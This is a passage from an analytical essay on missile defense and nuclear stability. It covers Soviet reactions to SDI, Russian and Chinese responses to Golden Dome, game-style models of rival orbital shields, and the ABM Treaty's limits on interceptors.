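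The defense industry was more enthusiastic. In July 1985 it won approval for a large research program to match SDI, with defenses on the ground and in orbit, though the government did not commit to deploying any of them. Most of the program's main projects were older than SDI. The industry also added nearly every Soviet space project to the program, including the Mir space station, probably to secure more reliable funding.

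A second response followed the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, where the Soviet Union offered deep cuts in offensive weapons but withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to limit SDI. Two days later the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, asked for ways to defeat an American shield. By July 1987 the ministries had proposed missiles with faster-burning engines, missiles that spin so that a laser can't keep heating one spot, better decoys, and weapons to destroy the shield's satellites. In one design, the heavy SS-18 missile would carry eight separate second stages, so interceptors would face eight targets early in the flight instead of one. Most of these projects used proven technology and were relatively cheap.

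| Soviet program | Start | Connection with SDI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skif, an anti-satellite laser in orbit | 1976 | An older project that sped up in 1985 | A test spacecraft failed to reach orbit in May 1987, and work soon stopped |
| Kontakt, an anti-satellite rocket fired from a fighter | 1984 | An answer to a similar American weapon outside SDI | The interceptor never flew |
| IS-MU, an upgraded anti-satellite system | By 1984 | An older system that industry later defended as an answer to SDI | In service from 1991 to 1993 |
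| Naryad-V, anti-satellite interceptors on missiles in silos | 1985 | Part of the first response | One flight test, in 1990 |
| Albatros, a gliding warhead | 1987 | A way to get past an American shield | Two flight tests in 1990 and another in 2004 |

In 1987 the Soviet Union planned measures to protect its missiles and get them past a shield, but it put none of these measures into service. It intended to use them only if the superpowers failed to agree on reducing their missiles or the United States left the ABM Treaty. Still, having the plans gave Soviet leaders enough confidence to stop insisting on limits to SDI, and in December 1987 they signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles.

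Some American writers credit SDI with helping to win the Cold War by starting a competition that the Soviet Union could not afford. Podvig's evidence counts strongly against this. The most expensive Soviet programs were older than SDI, and most of the rest remained plans. Soviet officials said little about moving money from weapons to civilian uses until about 1988, after the main decisions about SDI. Podvig concludes that SDI obstructed arms control and strengthened the Soviet officials who benefited from an arms race. Kataev's papers are better evidence of the ministries' plans than of Gorbachev's private fears, but the claim about cost is mostly about what the ministries did.

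### From the ABM Treaty to Putin's new weapons

President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002. Over the following years, the United States placed 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. They were meant to stop missiles from states such as North Korea and Iran, not advanced Russian or Chinese ones, according to the Heritage Foundation chapter *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* (Peters, 2026).

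Putin's first reaction was mild. Raymond Wang and Lachlan MacKenzie recount in *Golden Dome for America*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, that he privately promised countermeasures in 2000 and said in 2001 that an American shield would not undermine Russian security because Russia could overcome it. Russia then worked on new weapons largely in secret, according to NTI, an American organization that works to reduce nuclear dangers.

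On March 1, 2018, Putin presented these weapons in his annual address to parliament. TASS's *Russia makes rapid headway in making new strategic weapons* quotes him asking what Russia had done about American missile defense "apart from protests and warnings". His spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the weapons "nothing but the response" to the American withdrawal, Good Morning America reported. A Pentagon spokeswoman, Dana White, denied that the American shield was the reason, saying the Russians knew very well it was not about them.

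Some of the five main weapons described in the Arms Control Association's *New Russian Weapons Raise Arms Race Fears* make little sense without a missile shield to evade, but Russia would probably have wanted others even without one.

| Weapon | What it is | Would Russia want it if there were no American shield? |
|---|---|---|
| Sarmat | A heavy missile to replace the old SS-18 | Yes, but perhaps not its ability to attack over the South Pole, which avoids most American radars |
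| Avangard | A warhead that glides and maneuvers in the atmosphere | Probably much less |
| Burevestnik | A nuclear-powered cruise missile with a reported range of up to 20,000 km | Probably not |
| Poseidon | A long-range nuclear torpedo | Probably not |
| Kinzhal | A missile launched from an aircraft | Yes; Russia has used it in Ukraine |

Avangard is the same kind of weapon as Albatros and probably descends from it. If so, a weapon that Putin presented as a response to the 2002 American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty began in 1987 as a response to SDI. This supports his claim that American shields led Russia to build it, but it also suggests that a design bureau could propose its favorite project as the response to each new shield.

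The size of the American shield does not explain these weapons. *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs* (Obering 2026), an Atlantic Council paper, cites an estimate that Russia has 330 long-range missiles on land and 192 on submarines, many of which carry several warheads. The shield's 44 interceptors could not stop a full attack by such a force. Putin's stated worry, according to the Lowy Institute, was that the system might eventually intercept all of Russia's missiles, which would mean "the complete devaluation of Russia's nuclear potential". He may also have been thinking about voters, since he gave the speech less than three weeks before a presidential election. Brookings noted that he turned to the weapons after an hour on economic and domestic matters, and that one of his videos showed warheads heading for what looked like Florida.

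### Golden Dome

On January 27, 2025, President Trump ordered the development of a much larger shield, which he soon renamed Golden Dome. Obering, a former head of the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency, quotes the order as promising to defend against "any foreign aerial attack on the Homeland". It covers ballistic, hypersonic and advanced cruise missiles from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". In 2022, by contrast, the Biden administration had said American defenses were neither intended nor able to stop a Russian or Chinese attack, according to the French study *Les fausses promesses du Golden Dome* (Wohrer and Fayet, 2026).

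Under the plan, satellites would detect and track missiles, interceptors in orbit would hit them while their engines were burning, and interceptors on land and at sea would try to stop the rest. The order also calls for ways to defeat missiles before launch, which officials call "left of launch". Obering includes cyberattacks and electronic warfare in this category. This may be the most threatening part of the plan for a rival that relies on retaliation, because it would disable missiles while they were still on the rival's territory.

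Nobody can say what Golden Dome will cost, because the administration has published so little about its design.

| Estimate | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| White House, May 2025 | $175 billion | The whole system, complete by January 2029 |
| Pentagon, March 2026 | $185 billion | The first phases |
| Todd Harrison, American Enterprise Institute, 2025 | $252 billion to $3.6 trillion | Several possible designs over 20 years |

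The interceptors in orbit account for most of the difference. Stein and colleagues assume a price of $1.3 million each, which they call a best case for the defender. The navy's newest SM-3 interceptor costs nearly $30 million. They also expect about a fifth of the satellites to fall out of orbit or fail each year, so keeping a constellation going for 20 years means paying for it four or five times.

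Trump said the finished system would stop very close to 100 percent of missiles. Even the $3.6 trillion design would probably fall short of this, according to *Golden Dome for America and its Impact on Nuclear Strategic Stability* (Ayala Arboleda and Sooi, 2026), a report on a series of expert webinars. Congress provided about $24 billion in 2025, including $5.6 billion for interceptors in orbit. In April 2026 the Space Force announced contracts with 12 companies to develop these interceptors, and it plans to demonstrate an initial capability in 2028. The program's director, General Michael Guetlein, said in April 2026 that he would not build the interceptors if they proved unaffordable or impossible to produce in large numbers.

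By then, Golden Dome had strained relations with an ally. In January 2026 Trump justified his attempt to take over Greenland by saying the island was needed for Golden Dome, although a 1951 agreement with Denmark already allowed the United States to build military facilities there.

The following month, New START expired. This 2010 treaty had limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, and the two countries had already used the one extension it allowed. Russia can now legally add warheads to its existing missiles, and could do so quickly, according to Lamb and Grego's *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* (2026). This will make it harder to tell what Golden Dome has caused. If Russia adds warheads in the next few years, it may be trying to overwhelm the shield or simply taking advantage of the treaty's end.

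### Chinese and Russian reactions

China's government accuses the United States of seeking "absolute security", meaning safety for itself without regard for anyone else's. Its foreign ministry also claimed that Golden Dome violates the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit but not ordinary interceptors. China itself has tested a fractional orbital bombardment system, which sends a weapon into orbit and brings it down before it completes a full circuit. Russia reportedly plans to put a nuclear weapon in orbit, and Wang and MacKenzie call the Russian position highly hypocritical.

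In a joint statement on May 8, 2025, China and Russia repeated the substance of Andropov's argument. They said that the United States and its allies could strike first with long-range weapons and then use their defenses against "a radically weakened retaliatory strike". Chinese experts also pointed out that earlier American administrations had built their shield against small nuclear states. Guo Xiaobing, who directs an arms control center in Beijing, objected particularly to plans to defeat missiles before launch.

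Many of the same people doubt that Golden Dome will work. Chinese analysts expect technical delays and rising costs, and some wonder whether the program will outlast Trump. In Russia, Kokoshin, who dismissed SDI in the 1980s, thinks Golden Dome depends on whether the United States can keep borrowing and whether Trump's movement keeps winning elections. Deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said in May 2025 that Russia must take the system very seriously, but that Russian missiles could reliably break through any defense.

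Chinese analysts have been vague about how China should respond. Stein and colleagues report that Chinese diplomats and military specialists had earlier spoken of an "Andropov solution", meaning cheap countermeasures like those the Soviet Union planned. Wang and MacKenzie expect China and Russia to put more effort into existing programs, such as China's hypersonic weapons and Russia's Burevestnik and Poseidon, instead of starting new ones.

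### Whether rivals were building anyway

Lamb and Grego argue that Golden Dome will almost certainly increase the nuclear threat to the United States, whether or not it works. They expect Russia and China to deploy more warheads and weapons that can evade or attack the shield. Brookings' *The right dome for America* (2026) likewise warns that the system could cause an arms race without providing the promised protection.

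Supporters reply that the arms race began before Golden Dome. Clayton Swope and Melissa Dalton, in CSIS's *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity*, point out that China has tripled its nuclear arsenal since 2020 and that Russia was already deploying new kinds of nuclear weapons. Peters thinks America's vulnerability is the cause, because rivals build long-range weapons when they see they can use them to threaten the American homeland.

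On Golden Dome, the dates clearly favor the supporters, because the Chinese and Russian moves came before Trump signed his order. Putin presented his new weapons in 2018, and analysts found hundreds of new Chinese missile silos in 2021. The Pentagon estimated China's warhead stockpile in the low 200s in 2020 and at more than 600 in 2024. Wang and MacKenzie expect China to see Golden Dome as a vindication of its build-up rather than a reason for it.

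The earlier American shield is harder to rule out as a cause. China's long-range force was so small in 2001 that even 44 interceptors could have mattered a great deal. But most of those interceptors were in place long before the build-up accelerated around 2020. Growing American ambitions might explain the delay. In its defense act for 2017, Congress dropped the word "limited" from its description of the attacks the shield should stop. China may equally have wanted more of its warheads to survive a first strike, or to discourage the United States from defending Taiwan. More warheads would serve all these purposes, so their number is weak evidence of why China built them.

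The kinds of weapons rivals have built are stronger evidence of missile defense's influence. An ordinary missile can already reach the United States, so a country has much less reason to develop a gliding warhead or an orbital bombardment system if there is no shield to avoid. Peters himself says that many of the new weapons "are optimized to overwhelm or evade U.S. missile defenses", which is hard to reconcile with the view that American vulnerability alone explains them. Most plausibly, Russia and China would have modernized their forces anyway, but American missile defense influenced what they built and probably, to some extent, how much.

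Golden Dome's effect on China's nuclear arsenal may be hard to measure, because the Pentagon's forecasts of that arsenal have been unreliable. Before Trump signed his order, the Pentagon was predicting that China would have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. If China ends up with 1,500, critics will be able to say that the shield contributed, but the larger number might only mean that the forecast was wrong again. In 2020 the Pentagon expected the stockpile to at least double by 2030, and it had nearly tripled by 2024.

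Swope and Dalton also argue that China and Russia would object to any strong American homeland defense, even one without interceptors in orbit. They are probably right, but the objections may still be sincere, because a country that relies on retaliation has reason to dislike any shield that might weaken its ability to retaliate. The objections have varied in strength. Soviet leaders stopped insisting on limits to SDI once they had countermeasures they trusted, and Putin was much calmer in 2001 than in 2018.

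Finally, Swope and Dalton hope that Golden Dome will lead to new talks, in which each side could explain its intentions. The 1980s offer limited support for this. The superpowers did negotiate while SDI was under way, but Podvig finds that the program made agreement harder, and the Soviet Union never offered to trade its missiles for limits on SDI. In the same article, Swope and Dalton also write that the United States "should anchor U.S. security on superiority". China and Russia had already accused it of this in their joint statement, so American negotiators could hardly reassure them by explaining that this was the intention.

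### Reacting to a shield that may fail

Russia and China have reason to spend money on defeating Golden Dome even if their experts expect it to fail, partly because new missiles take many years to develop. In 1987 Soviet planners did not expect their next generation of missiles until the mid-1990s, so they had to decide how to defeat a shield long before they could know whether it would work. Lamb and Grego argue that rivals likewise respond to what they think Golden Dome might become, and that its large budget and ambitious goals give them reason to worry.

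Suppose, using invented numbers, that a Russian planner sees a 10 percent chance that the shield will work in 15 years. He values Russia's ability to retaliate at 1,000, and countermeasures that would preserve it cost 20 but also take 15 years. If he does nothing, the expected loss is 100, so he should begin now even though he thinks the shield will probably fail. Doing nothing would make sense only if he put the chance below 2 percent.

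Some countermeasures require small enough sacrifices to make this an easy decision. The American physicist Richard Garwin estimated in 1990 that a missile could burn for only 100 seconds if it were 5 percent heavier. Another study from the SDI years found that a missile could burn for just 60 seconds if it gave up less than 20 percent of its payload. In the earlier example of four North Korean missiles, cutting the burn time from 100 seconds to 60 raises the number of interceptors needed from about 5,600 to about 31,000.

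A faster missile does little harm to stability, because it only restores its owner's ability to retaliate. Weapons that attack the shield are more dangerous. A 1990 study at an American weapons laboratory estimated that small anti-satellite rockets would cost about one-fortieth as much as the undefended interceptors they destroyed. A government that relied on such rockets might have to fire them early in a crisis, before it launched any missiles. Russia and China have both tested anti-satellite weapons, and in February 2026 North Korea's ruling party announced that it wanted them too. Stein and colleagues therefore worry much more about weapons that attack the shield than about faster missiles or extra warheads.

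Rivals may also overestimate the shield. According to Ayala Arboleda and Sooi, even respected Chinese technical experts tend to credit the United States with more capability than it has. Influential Chinese space experts simulated the United States using Starlink, a network of communications satellites, to stop hundreds of Chinese missiles, but most foreign experts dismissed the analysis. An American president's promise of nearly perfect protection makes this worse, because Chinese officials may doubt the promise but still hesitate to risk their country's deterrent on that doubt.

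Rivals also respond to shields for reasons that have little to do with whether they work. Wang and MacKenzie think that what China infers about American hostility from Golden Dome may matter at least as much as anything the system achieves technically. This fits Glaser's argument that a defense can make a rival more insecure just by worsening its opinion of the state that builds the defense. A rival's weapons makers also have an interest in taking a shield seriously, as Soviet industry did in 1985.

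But the Soviet case also shows that a government can prepare for a shield without building much. In the late 1980s, Soviet leaders could keep most of their countermeasures at the planning stage because the ABM Treaty was still in force and talks on reducing missiles were progressing. They intended to reconsider if either changed. The United States left the treaty in 2002, and since February 2026 no agreement has limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. A Russian planner who applied the 1987 reasoning today would move the countermeasures beyond the planning stage.

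## What happens when two rivals each have a shield

Besides building weapons to defeat a rival's shield, a state can build a shield of its own. If both have shields, this might restrain them, since neither could threaten the other while staying safe itself. It might also give each state a reason to destroy the other's shield before losing its own.

In *SDI* (1988), Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found that the planners of the Strategic Defense Initiative had not seriously studied what would happen if both superpowers had comparable systems in space. The planners assumed that American technology would stay ahead. The office warned that two such systems could put "a high premium on striking first at the other side's defenses".

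They also found that the American satellites could survive only if the United States controlled certain sectors of space and kept Soviet weapons out of them. A Soviet shield in the same orbits would have needed the same control, which the two countries could not both have had. The Soviet Union could have contested that control even without a working shield, because weapons not yet good enough to stop missiles can often destroy satellites. The analysts expected this to encourage a race to control access to space as early as possible.

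### A duel between two shields

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each side has 100 platforms in orbit, armed with lasers or other weapons that can fire repeatedly. The side that strikes first disables 80 of the other's platforms. The remaining 20 fire back and disable 16. The first striker now has 84 platforms and its rival has 20.

Suppose also that each government cares only about how many of its own platforms it keeps. If it strikes first, it keeps 84. If it waits, it keeps 100 if the rival does nothing and 20 if the rival strikes. If the chance that the rival will strike is *p*, a government that waits keeps 100 − 80*p* platforms on average, so striking first is better once *p* exceeds 20 percent. A government could therefore do better by attacking even if it believed that its rival would probably never attack.

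Two status-quo states can reach the point of striking first through fear alone. Say A sees a 10 percent chance that B is greedy and will attack. If B is not greedy, A sees a 15 percent chance that B is frightened enough to attack anyway. The total chance of an attack is 23.5 percent, so A should strike first, even though it is 90 percent sure that B is not greedy. A greedy state can have reason to strike first without this fear. If it cares about its lead over its rival, a first strike puts it 64 platforms ahead, while peace leaves the two level.

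The duel leaves out the damage from war, which could be enormous if the fighting turned nuclear. If war harms each side as much as losing another 40 platforms would, whoever starts it, striking first is worthwhile only when the chance of a rival strike exceeds 47 percent. Part of that harm comes from debris, and O'Meara notes in *Self-defence in outer space* that debris from anti-satellite weapons threatens other satellites. These would include the attacker's own.

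### When striking first stops paying

The advantage of striking first depends on how the weapons work. The table changes one assumption at a time and again leaves out the cost of war.

| Assumption | First striker keeps | Rival keeps | Striking first pays if the chance of a rival strike exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original duel | 84 | 20 | 20% |
| Hardened platforms: a first strike disables only 30 | 79 | 70 | 70% |
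| Slow attack: the victim fires all its weapons before losing them | 20 | 20 | Never pays |
| Each side also has hidden ground weapons that can disable 80 platforms | 20 | 0 | 80% |
| Both sides quickly replace 90% of their losses | 98 | 92 | 20% |
| Neither shield can hit the other | 100 | 100 | Never pays |
| Each platform is one single-use interceptor | 0 | 20 | Never pays |
| Each platform carries ten single-use rockets | 92 | 1 | 8% |

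In the original duel, the critical chance equals the share of the victim's platforms that survive the first strike, which is 20 percent. The two are also equal when the platforms are hardened, but at 70 percent. Protecting platforms therefore makes both sides safer, even though neither gives up any weapons.

Ground weapons help by giving each side a kind of second-strike capability against the other's shield. In its 1985 study of missile defense, the Office of Technology Assessment thought the situation would be extremely unstable if each side's shield were vulnerable only to the other's. Destroying the rival's shield would then also remove the only threat to the attacker's own. If the victim has ground weapons that can reach the attacker's shield, both sides may lose their shields and return to relying on retaliation.

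Replacing lost platforms does not change the 20 percent figure, because the attacker can replace its losses too. But it reduces what is at stake from 80 platforms to 8, so the cost of war matters more. With the war cost of 40 platforms used earlier, the critical chance rises from 47 to 87 percent. However, the replacements have to arrive before the rival's missiles do, and a rival that could destroy the original platforms might also destroy their replacements as they reached orbit.

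The last two rows illustrate Jervis's point about missiles with one warhead and missiles with several. An interceptor that destroys itself on impact is a poor weapon against an equal number of others like it, since the attacker uses up 100 to disable 80. In the last row, the attacker fires three rockets at each enemy platform. Each rocket has an 80 percent chance of hitting, so the attacker destroys all but about one platform and still has most of its rockets. The first American system planned in the 1980s would have used satellites carrying about ten rockets each, whereas some recent proposals put a single interceptor on each satellite. Using single interceptors could greatly reduce the temptation to strike first.

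However, a first strike may succeed locally even when it would fail against the whole constellation. In the earlier North Korean example, only about four of 5,600 interceptors were within reach of the launch site at any moment. Wright (2026) points out in *Space-based Missile Defense* that cheap, short-range rockets could destroy such satellites before they passed overhead, opening a hole for long-range missiles. The congressional analysts similarly worried in 1988 that Soviet weapons in well-chosen orbits could briefly outnumber the American ones over Soviet missile fields.

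The conditions in the safest rows may also be hard to achieve. A slow attack is safe only if the victim recognizes it, and a space mine, a satellite that follows another and explodes on command, would give almost no warning. On the ground, two distant countries could protect themselves with short-range interceptors that cannot reach each other, but weapons in orbit would constantly pass close to one another.

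### Clashes that nobody intends

Two shields could also start fighting without either government deciding to attack. Gallagher and Sankaran distinguish the risk of a deliberate war from the risk of one that nobody wanted, which might begin with a false warning or an accident. They add that the same false alarm or collision is much more dangerous when relations are bad. In February 2009 a dead Russian military satellite and a working American communications satellite collided and destroyed each other, and neither government treated it as an attack. They might have reacted differently if the satellites had been armed and the countries close to war.

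One proposed remedy is a keep-out zone, a region around a satellite that other countries' satellites may not enter. War on the Rocks distinguishes this from a minimum safe distance, which is meant to prevent accidents, whereas a keep-out zone is for security and its owner might defend it by force. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Anti-Satellite Weapons, Countermeasures, and Arms Control* (1985) found that such zones could offer real protection against space mines. But to protect a moderately hardened satellite from a nuclear weapon, a zone would have to extend several hundred kilometers, and low orbits were already too crowded for that. It was also legally unsettled whether a state could declare a zone on its own or defend it by force.

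Two orbital shields would make the crowding far worse. Wright examines a proposal from the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton for 1,000 to 2,000 interceptor satellites at altitudes of 300 to 600 kilometers. Suppose two rivals each had 2,000, spread evenly around the globe at 500 kilometers. A zone with a radius of only 100 kilometers would cover about 31,000 of the 590 million square kilometers at that altitude, so it would contain an average of 0.1 enemy satellites. Across one side's 2,000 zones, that makes about 200 intrusions at any moment. A satellite crossing the middle of a zone at a right angle to the other satellite's path would leave in less than 20 seconds. Neither side could enforce its zones without shooting down the other's shield.

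The rivals could agree to treat a satellite as a threat only if it unexpectedly leaves its announced orbit. That would remove nearly all of these alarms, but satellites sometimes have to move to avoid debris. If each of the 2,000 satellites makes one unannounced maneuver a year, and the other side's software misclassifies one in 1,000 of these maneuvers as an attack, there will be two false alarms a year.

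People would have little time to catch the mistake. An interceptor approaching at 4 kilometers per second covers 100 kilometers in 25 seconds. The Office of Technology Assessment recognized in 1985 that requiring human approval would leave a shield extremely little time to respond, especially when defending itself. It described a compromise in which the shield would need approval to fire on ordinary days but could fire at missiles by itself during a crisis. This would give an attacker more reason to strike on an ordinary day. It would also remove human review during a crisis, when each side is most likely to misread the other.

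If only one rival has a shield, a mistake might end with the loss of a harmless rocket and a furious protest, but if both do, the second shield may react. Suppose B launches a weather satellite, and A's shield mistakes the rocket for a missile and fires several interceptors. B's shield detects weapons leaving orbit near its own platforms and fires on A's remaining weapons, and A's shield fires back. The two shields could destroy much of each other within minutes, before A's government learned what the rocket was carrying.

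Measures against deliberate attack can make such accidents worse. A designer could set a space weapon to explode whenever something hit it, so that an enemy would gain less by striking first. But the 1985 study of anti-satellite weapons warned that a meteoroid might then set off a chain reaction that destroyed every satellite. Human review prevents some accidents, but a shield that waits for approval will lose more platforms to a surprise attack.

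### Two shields as a check on power

A state with the only shield faces no clash between its system and a rival's, but little restrains it, as Jervis warned about invulnerable states. If its rival also has a shield, the first state's missiles threaten the rival much less. Neither state can dominate the other without first overcoming its shield, and a country that one of them bullies can turn to the other for help.

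Very good shields on both sides would also leave little to gain from starting a nuclear war. The Office of Technology Assessment reasoned that an aggressor who landed a few weapons would have to expect a few in return. If both sides also agreed to have fewer missiles, even an expensive shield could become effective, so the rivals could give defense the advantage through negotiation instead of waiting for better technology.

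Such an agreement would have to limit both sides' missiles and interceptors and let each side check the other's. In 1985, nobody had worked out the details. According to the 1988 study, precisely balanced shields and verifiable rules protecting both shields might also avoid the danger of a first strike. Design could help too, since a constellation of many small, cheap satellites is a poor target for expensive weapons when each shot does little damage to the whole.

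Equal shields might still make both sides bolder. In the earlier example based on Powell's model, a shield that prevented 90 percent of the damage raised the risk its owner would accept from 10 percent to 53 percent. If the same formula holds when both sides have such a shield, neither gains an advantage in resolve, but both will accept the higher risk. Crises would then be more likely to end in a nuclear attack, but the expected damage at that limit would fall by about half because each attack would do only a tenth as much harm. This assumes that the shields work as well as their owners believe.

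The case for mutual shields is therefore strongest when the defenses can stop missiles but cannot attack each other. Such defenses would protect both countries and give neither a reason to act quickly. For two constellations in the same low orbits, the case depends on hardened satellites, agreed rules and confidence that neither side is about to gain an advantage.

### How one breakthrough could overturn the balance

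A balance between shields is easier to upset than one based on retaliation. Suppose A and B have 1,000 warheads each and no shields, and A finds a way to destroy 80 percent of B's warheads before launch. B still has 200, enough to destroy A. Now suppose each side has a shield that stops 99 percent of warheads, and A finds a way to disable B's. A could land 1,000 warheads on B, while B could land only 10 on A. If A also destroyed 80 percent of B's warheads first, B could land two. The 1988 study described a similar outcome, in which the side that lost its shield would be open to nuclear blackmail.

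The breakthrough might come from a software flaw. The congressional analysts saw a significant chance that the shield would fail catastrophically in its first real battle, meaning that it would lose at least 90 percent of its performance. Hundreds of satellites running the same program may all share a flaw, and adding more of them will not help. The possibility of an unknown flaw can restrain both sides, because neither can be sure whether the shield will work. But if the rival finds or plants a flaw and keeps it secret, only the owner is still in doubt. AI that is good at finding flaws would make this more likely, and neither government could tell from the number of satellites that the balance had shifted.

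Gallagher and Sankaran observe that attempts to lock in a technological lead rarely work for long. This makes permanent domination less likely, but the years before the rival catches up may still be dangerous. A government that expects to lose its lead may prefer to fight early, like the declining state Van Evera describes, and its rival may fear such an attack.

The balance might never come about. The side that finished its shield first could shoot down the rockets carrying the other's into orbit. Knowing this, the slower side might attack the first shield during construction, which the 1988 study considered a possible Soviet response. The American Security Project's *Space-based Weapon Perils* adds that other states would come under pressure to use their nuclear weapons before a shield made them obsolete. Two shields would be most likely to coexist if the rivals built them at the same pace,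 but that would require much of the trust that the shields were supposed to make unnecessary.

### A third controller

Three rivals might each have a shield, such as the United States, Russia and China. Suppose a third state, C, joins the original duel with 100 platforms. If A attacks B, it still ends up with 84 platforms to B's 20, but C can then disable 80 of A's 84. If A attacks both at once, it disables 40 of each side's platforms, and their remaining 120 can disable 96 of A's 100. A therefore has much less reason to attack alone than it did with two sides.

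If A and B attack together, they have 200 platforms, enough to disable all of C's before any can fire back. Each state would therefore want a shield as strong as the other two combined, but the three cannot all have this. The same worry already influences American planning for other forces. Raju and Wan (2024), in *Escalation Risks at the Space–Nuclear Nexus*, report that in 2023 a congressional commission urged the United States to prepare for joint aggression by China and Russia. If the United States built a shield to match China's and Russia's combined, each of them would face one much larger than its own.

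A third controller also makes accidents harder to interpret. When a platform goes silent, its owner has to consider debris, a fault and two possible attackers. A state that wanted the other two to fight could attack one of them and try to make the other look responsible. Raju and Wan find that all three governments already think in worst-case terms about space and have left it unclear what would make them retaliate. The United States says that its nuclear weapons also deter some non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects, but does not say exactly which. China warns other countries not to cross "the red line of conflict" in space, without saying where that line is. In 2022 the head of Russia's space agency said that disabling any country's satellites could be a cause for war. Some experts interpret China's "proactive defence" as allowing it to act first when it has early warning of an attack.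 Under such a policy, China might treat an accidental clash between American and Russian shields as a sign that it would be attacked next, and act first.

Countries without shields would gain little from this balance and could lose by it. The Office of Technology Assessment noted in 1985 that a Soviet shield might make the British and French nuclear forces ineffective. In that case, Britain and France would have lost their own means of retaliation and become more dependent on the United States, even if the American and Soviet shields balanced each other.

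## Whether a worldwide shield could be made recognizably defensive

A worldwide shield is a system able to detect and neutralize threats anywhere, including on or above the territory of other states. Its controller is the state, organization or group that decides what to use it against. Even a controller who wanted only safety would have to convince everyone else, and a short argument suggests that it could not:

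1. A system that can neutralize threats anywhere can also neutralize a rival's forces, including those the rival needs to deter an attack.
2. Whether it does so depends on its controller's choice.
3. Rivals cannot verify that choice or bind later controllers to it.
4. When survival is at stake, states prepare for what others could do.

If all this is true, rivals will not accept the shield as purely defensive, even if no state is greedy. In the updating model, a state with a 4 percent chance of being greedy today has a 36 percent chance of being greedy in twenty years, and a shield could last that long.

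Some supporters of Golden Dome accept part of the argument. Swope and Dalton, writing for CSIS, say that any weapon can serve offense or defense, depending mainly on how it is used, so they want governments to explain their intentions in public, in private and in talks. But if a shield's purpose depends on its use, a rival has to trust everyone who will control it in the future, and no explanation given today can bind them. Changing the design so that one of the four premises is no longer true is more promising. Governments have tried this several times, and each time they gave up some protection.

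### Limiting what a shield can hit

A shield that cannot stop a rival's retaliation doesn't threaten that rival, whoever controls the shield. The ABM Treaty relied on this. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), as reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, barred each superpower from defending its whole territory or building "a base for such a defense". Each could defend two areas, one around its capital and one around some of its missile silos. Each area could have a radius of up to 150 kilometers and contain up to 100 interceptors. A 1974 protocol reduced the two areas to one.

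Other terms blocked ways to expand these small defenses quickly. The treaty banned interceptors at sea, in the air, in orbit or on mobile launchers, and it banned rapid-reload launchers. Neither side could give its air defenses the ability to stop long-range missiles. New early-warning radars had to be at the edge of the country, facing outward, where they could detect incoming missiles but were badly placed to guide interceptors over the interior. Neither side could deploy missile defenses abroad or give them to its allies.

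The ABM Treaty kept the two countries that signed it from shielding themselves against each other, because 100 interceptors around one area could not save a country from hundreds of warheads. It offered less reassurance to a state with a small arsenal, since even that limited defense could weaken a deterrent of only 20 missiles. It also left ordinary people with almost no protection. Reagan complained to Gorbachev at Reykjavik that the treaty left each country with no defense except the threat to blow up the other.

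The treaty limited defenses against long-range missiles but not defenses against shorter-range ones, and it never defined the difference between the two. After Iraq fired dozens of Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted better defenses against shorter-range missiles, and Russia feared that these would also work against its long-range missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* describes four years of bargaining over how to distinguish the two kinds of defense.

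The United States proposed to count an interceptor as long-range only if it had shown in a test that it could destroy a target moving faster than 5 kilometers per second. Russia objected that an interceptor might have this ability without demonstrating it, and also wanted to limit the interceptors' speed, numbers and locations. The two governments, with Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, signed a compromise in September 1997. Its terms are in the Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* (1997) and *Second Agreed Statement* (1997).

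| | Interceptors up to 3 km/s | Interceptors above 3 km/s |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest target allowed in tests | 5 km/s | 5 km/s |
| Longest-range target allowed in tests | 3,500 km | 3,500 km |
| Interceptors in orbit | Treated as faster than 3 km/s | Banned |
| Whether the system complies with the ABM Treaty | Yes, if it meets the test limits | Each country judges its own |

The range and speed limits on targets allow nearly the same missiles. A missile must reach a little over 5 kilometers per second to fly 3,500 kilometers, and about 7 to fly 10,000. China had a missile with the shorter range, so the United States could prepare for it without testing against anything resembling Russia's main force.

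A faster interceptor protects a larger area. An interceptor with 100 seconds to reach its target can cover a radius of 300 kilometers at 3 kilometers per second, or 450 kilometers at 4.5 kilometers per second. Covering the contiguous United States would take at least 29 bases with the slower interceptor and 13 with the faster one. A speed limit therefore makes a national shield more expensive but not impossible, which is why Russia also wanted to limit numbers and locations. The United States agreed only to the principle that the scale of these defenses would match the shorter-range threat each country faced.

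The agreements never took effect, and the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. Later events supported Russia's objection. In 1997 all five countries said they had no plans for ship-based interceptors faster than 4.5 kilometers per second. In November 2020 the U.S. Navy's SM-3 Block IIA, which has an estimated speed of 4.5 to 5.5 kilometers per second, destroyed a target built to resemble an intercontinental missile. The interceptor presumably had much of this ability before the test.

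Still, a limit on tests can offer other states some reassurance. A government planning a first strike needs to be confident that its shield will work, and it can hardly be confident in an interceptor it has never tested against the kind of target it would have to stop. But the limit also leaves the owner equally unsure of the shield if another state attacks first.

Orbits also physically limit which silos the interceptors can reach. In the earlier North Korean example, the interceptors never flew farther north or south than about 43 degrees, and each could reach less than 3 degrees beyond that. Russia's silo fields all lie above 50 degrees. To pass over the silos at Uzhur, a satellite would have to tilt its orbit by another 12.5 degrees, which takes a change in velocity of about 1.65 kilometers per second. That maneuver would use a lot of fuel, and anyone with a telescope could see the new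 orbit. Russia could therefore check that its silos were out of reach, but China could not, because its silos are at the same latitudes as North Korea. The United States would give up any chance of stopping a Russian missile from these orbits while the missile's engines burned.

### Offers to share a shield

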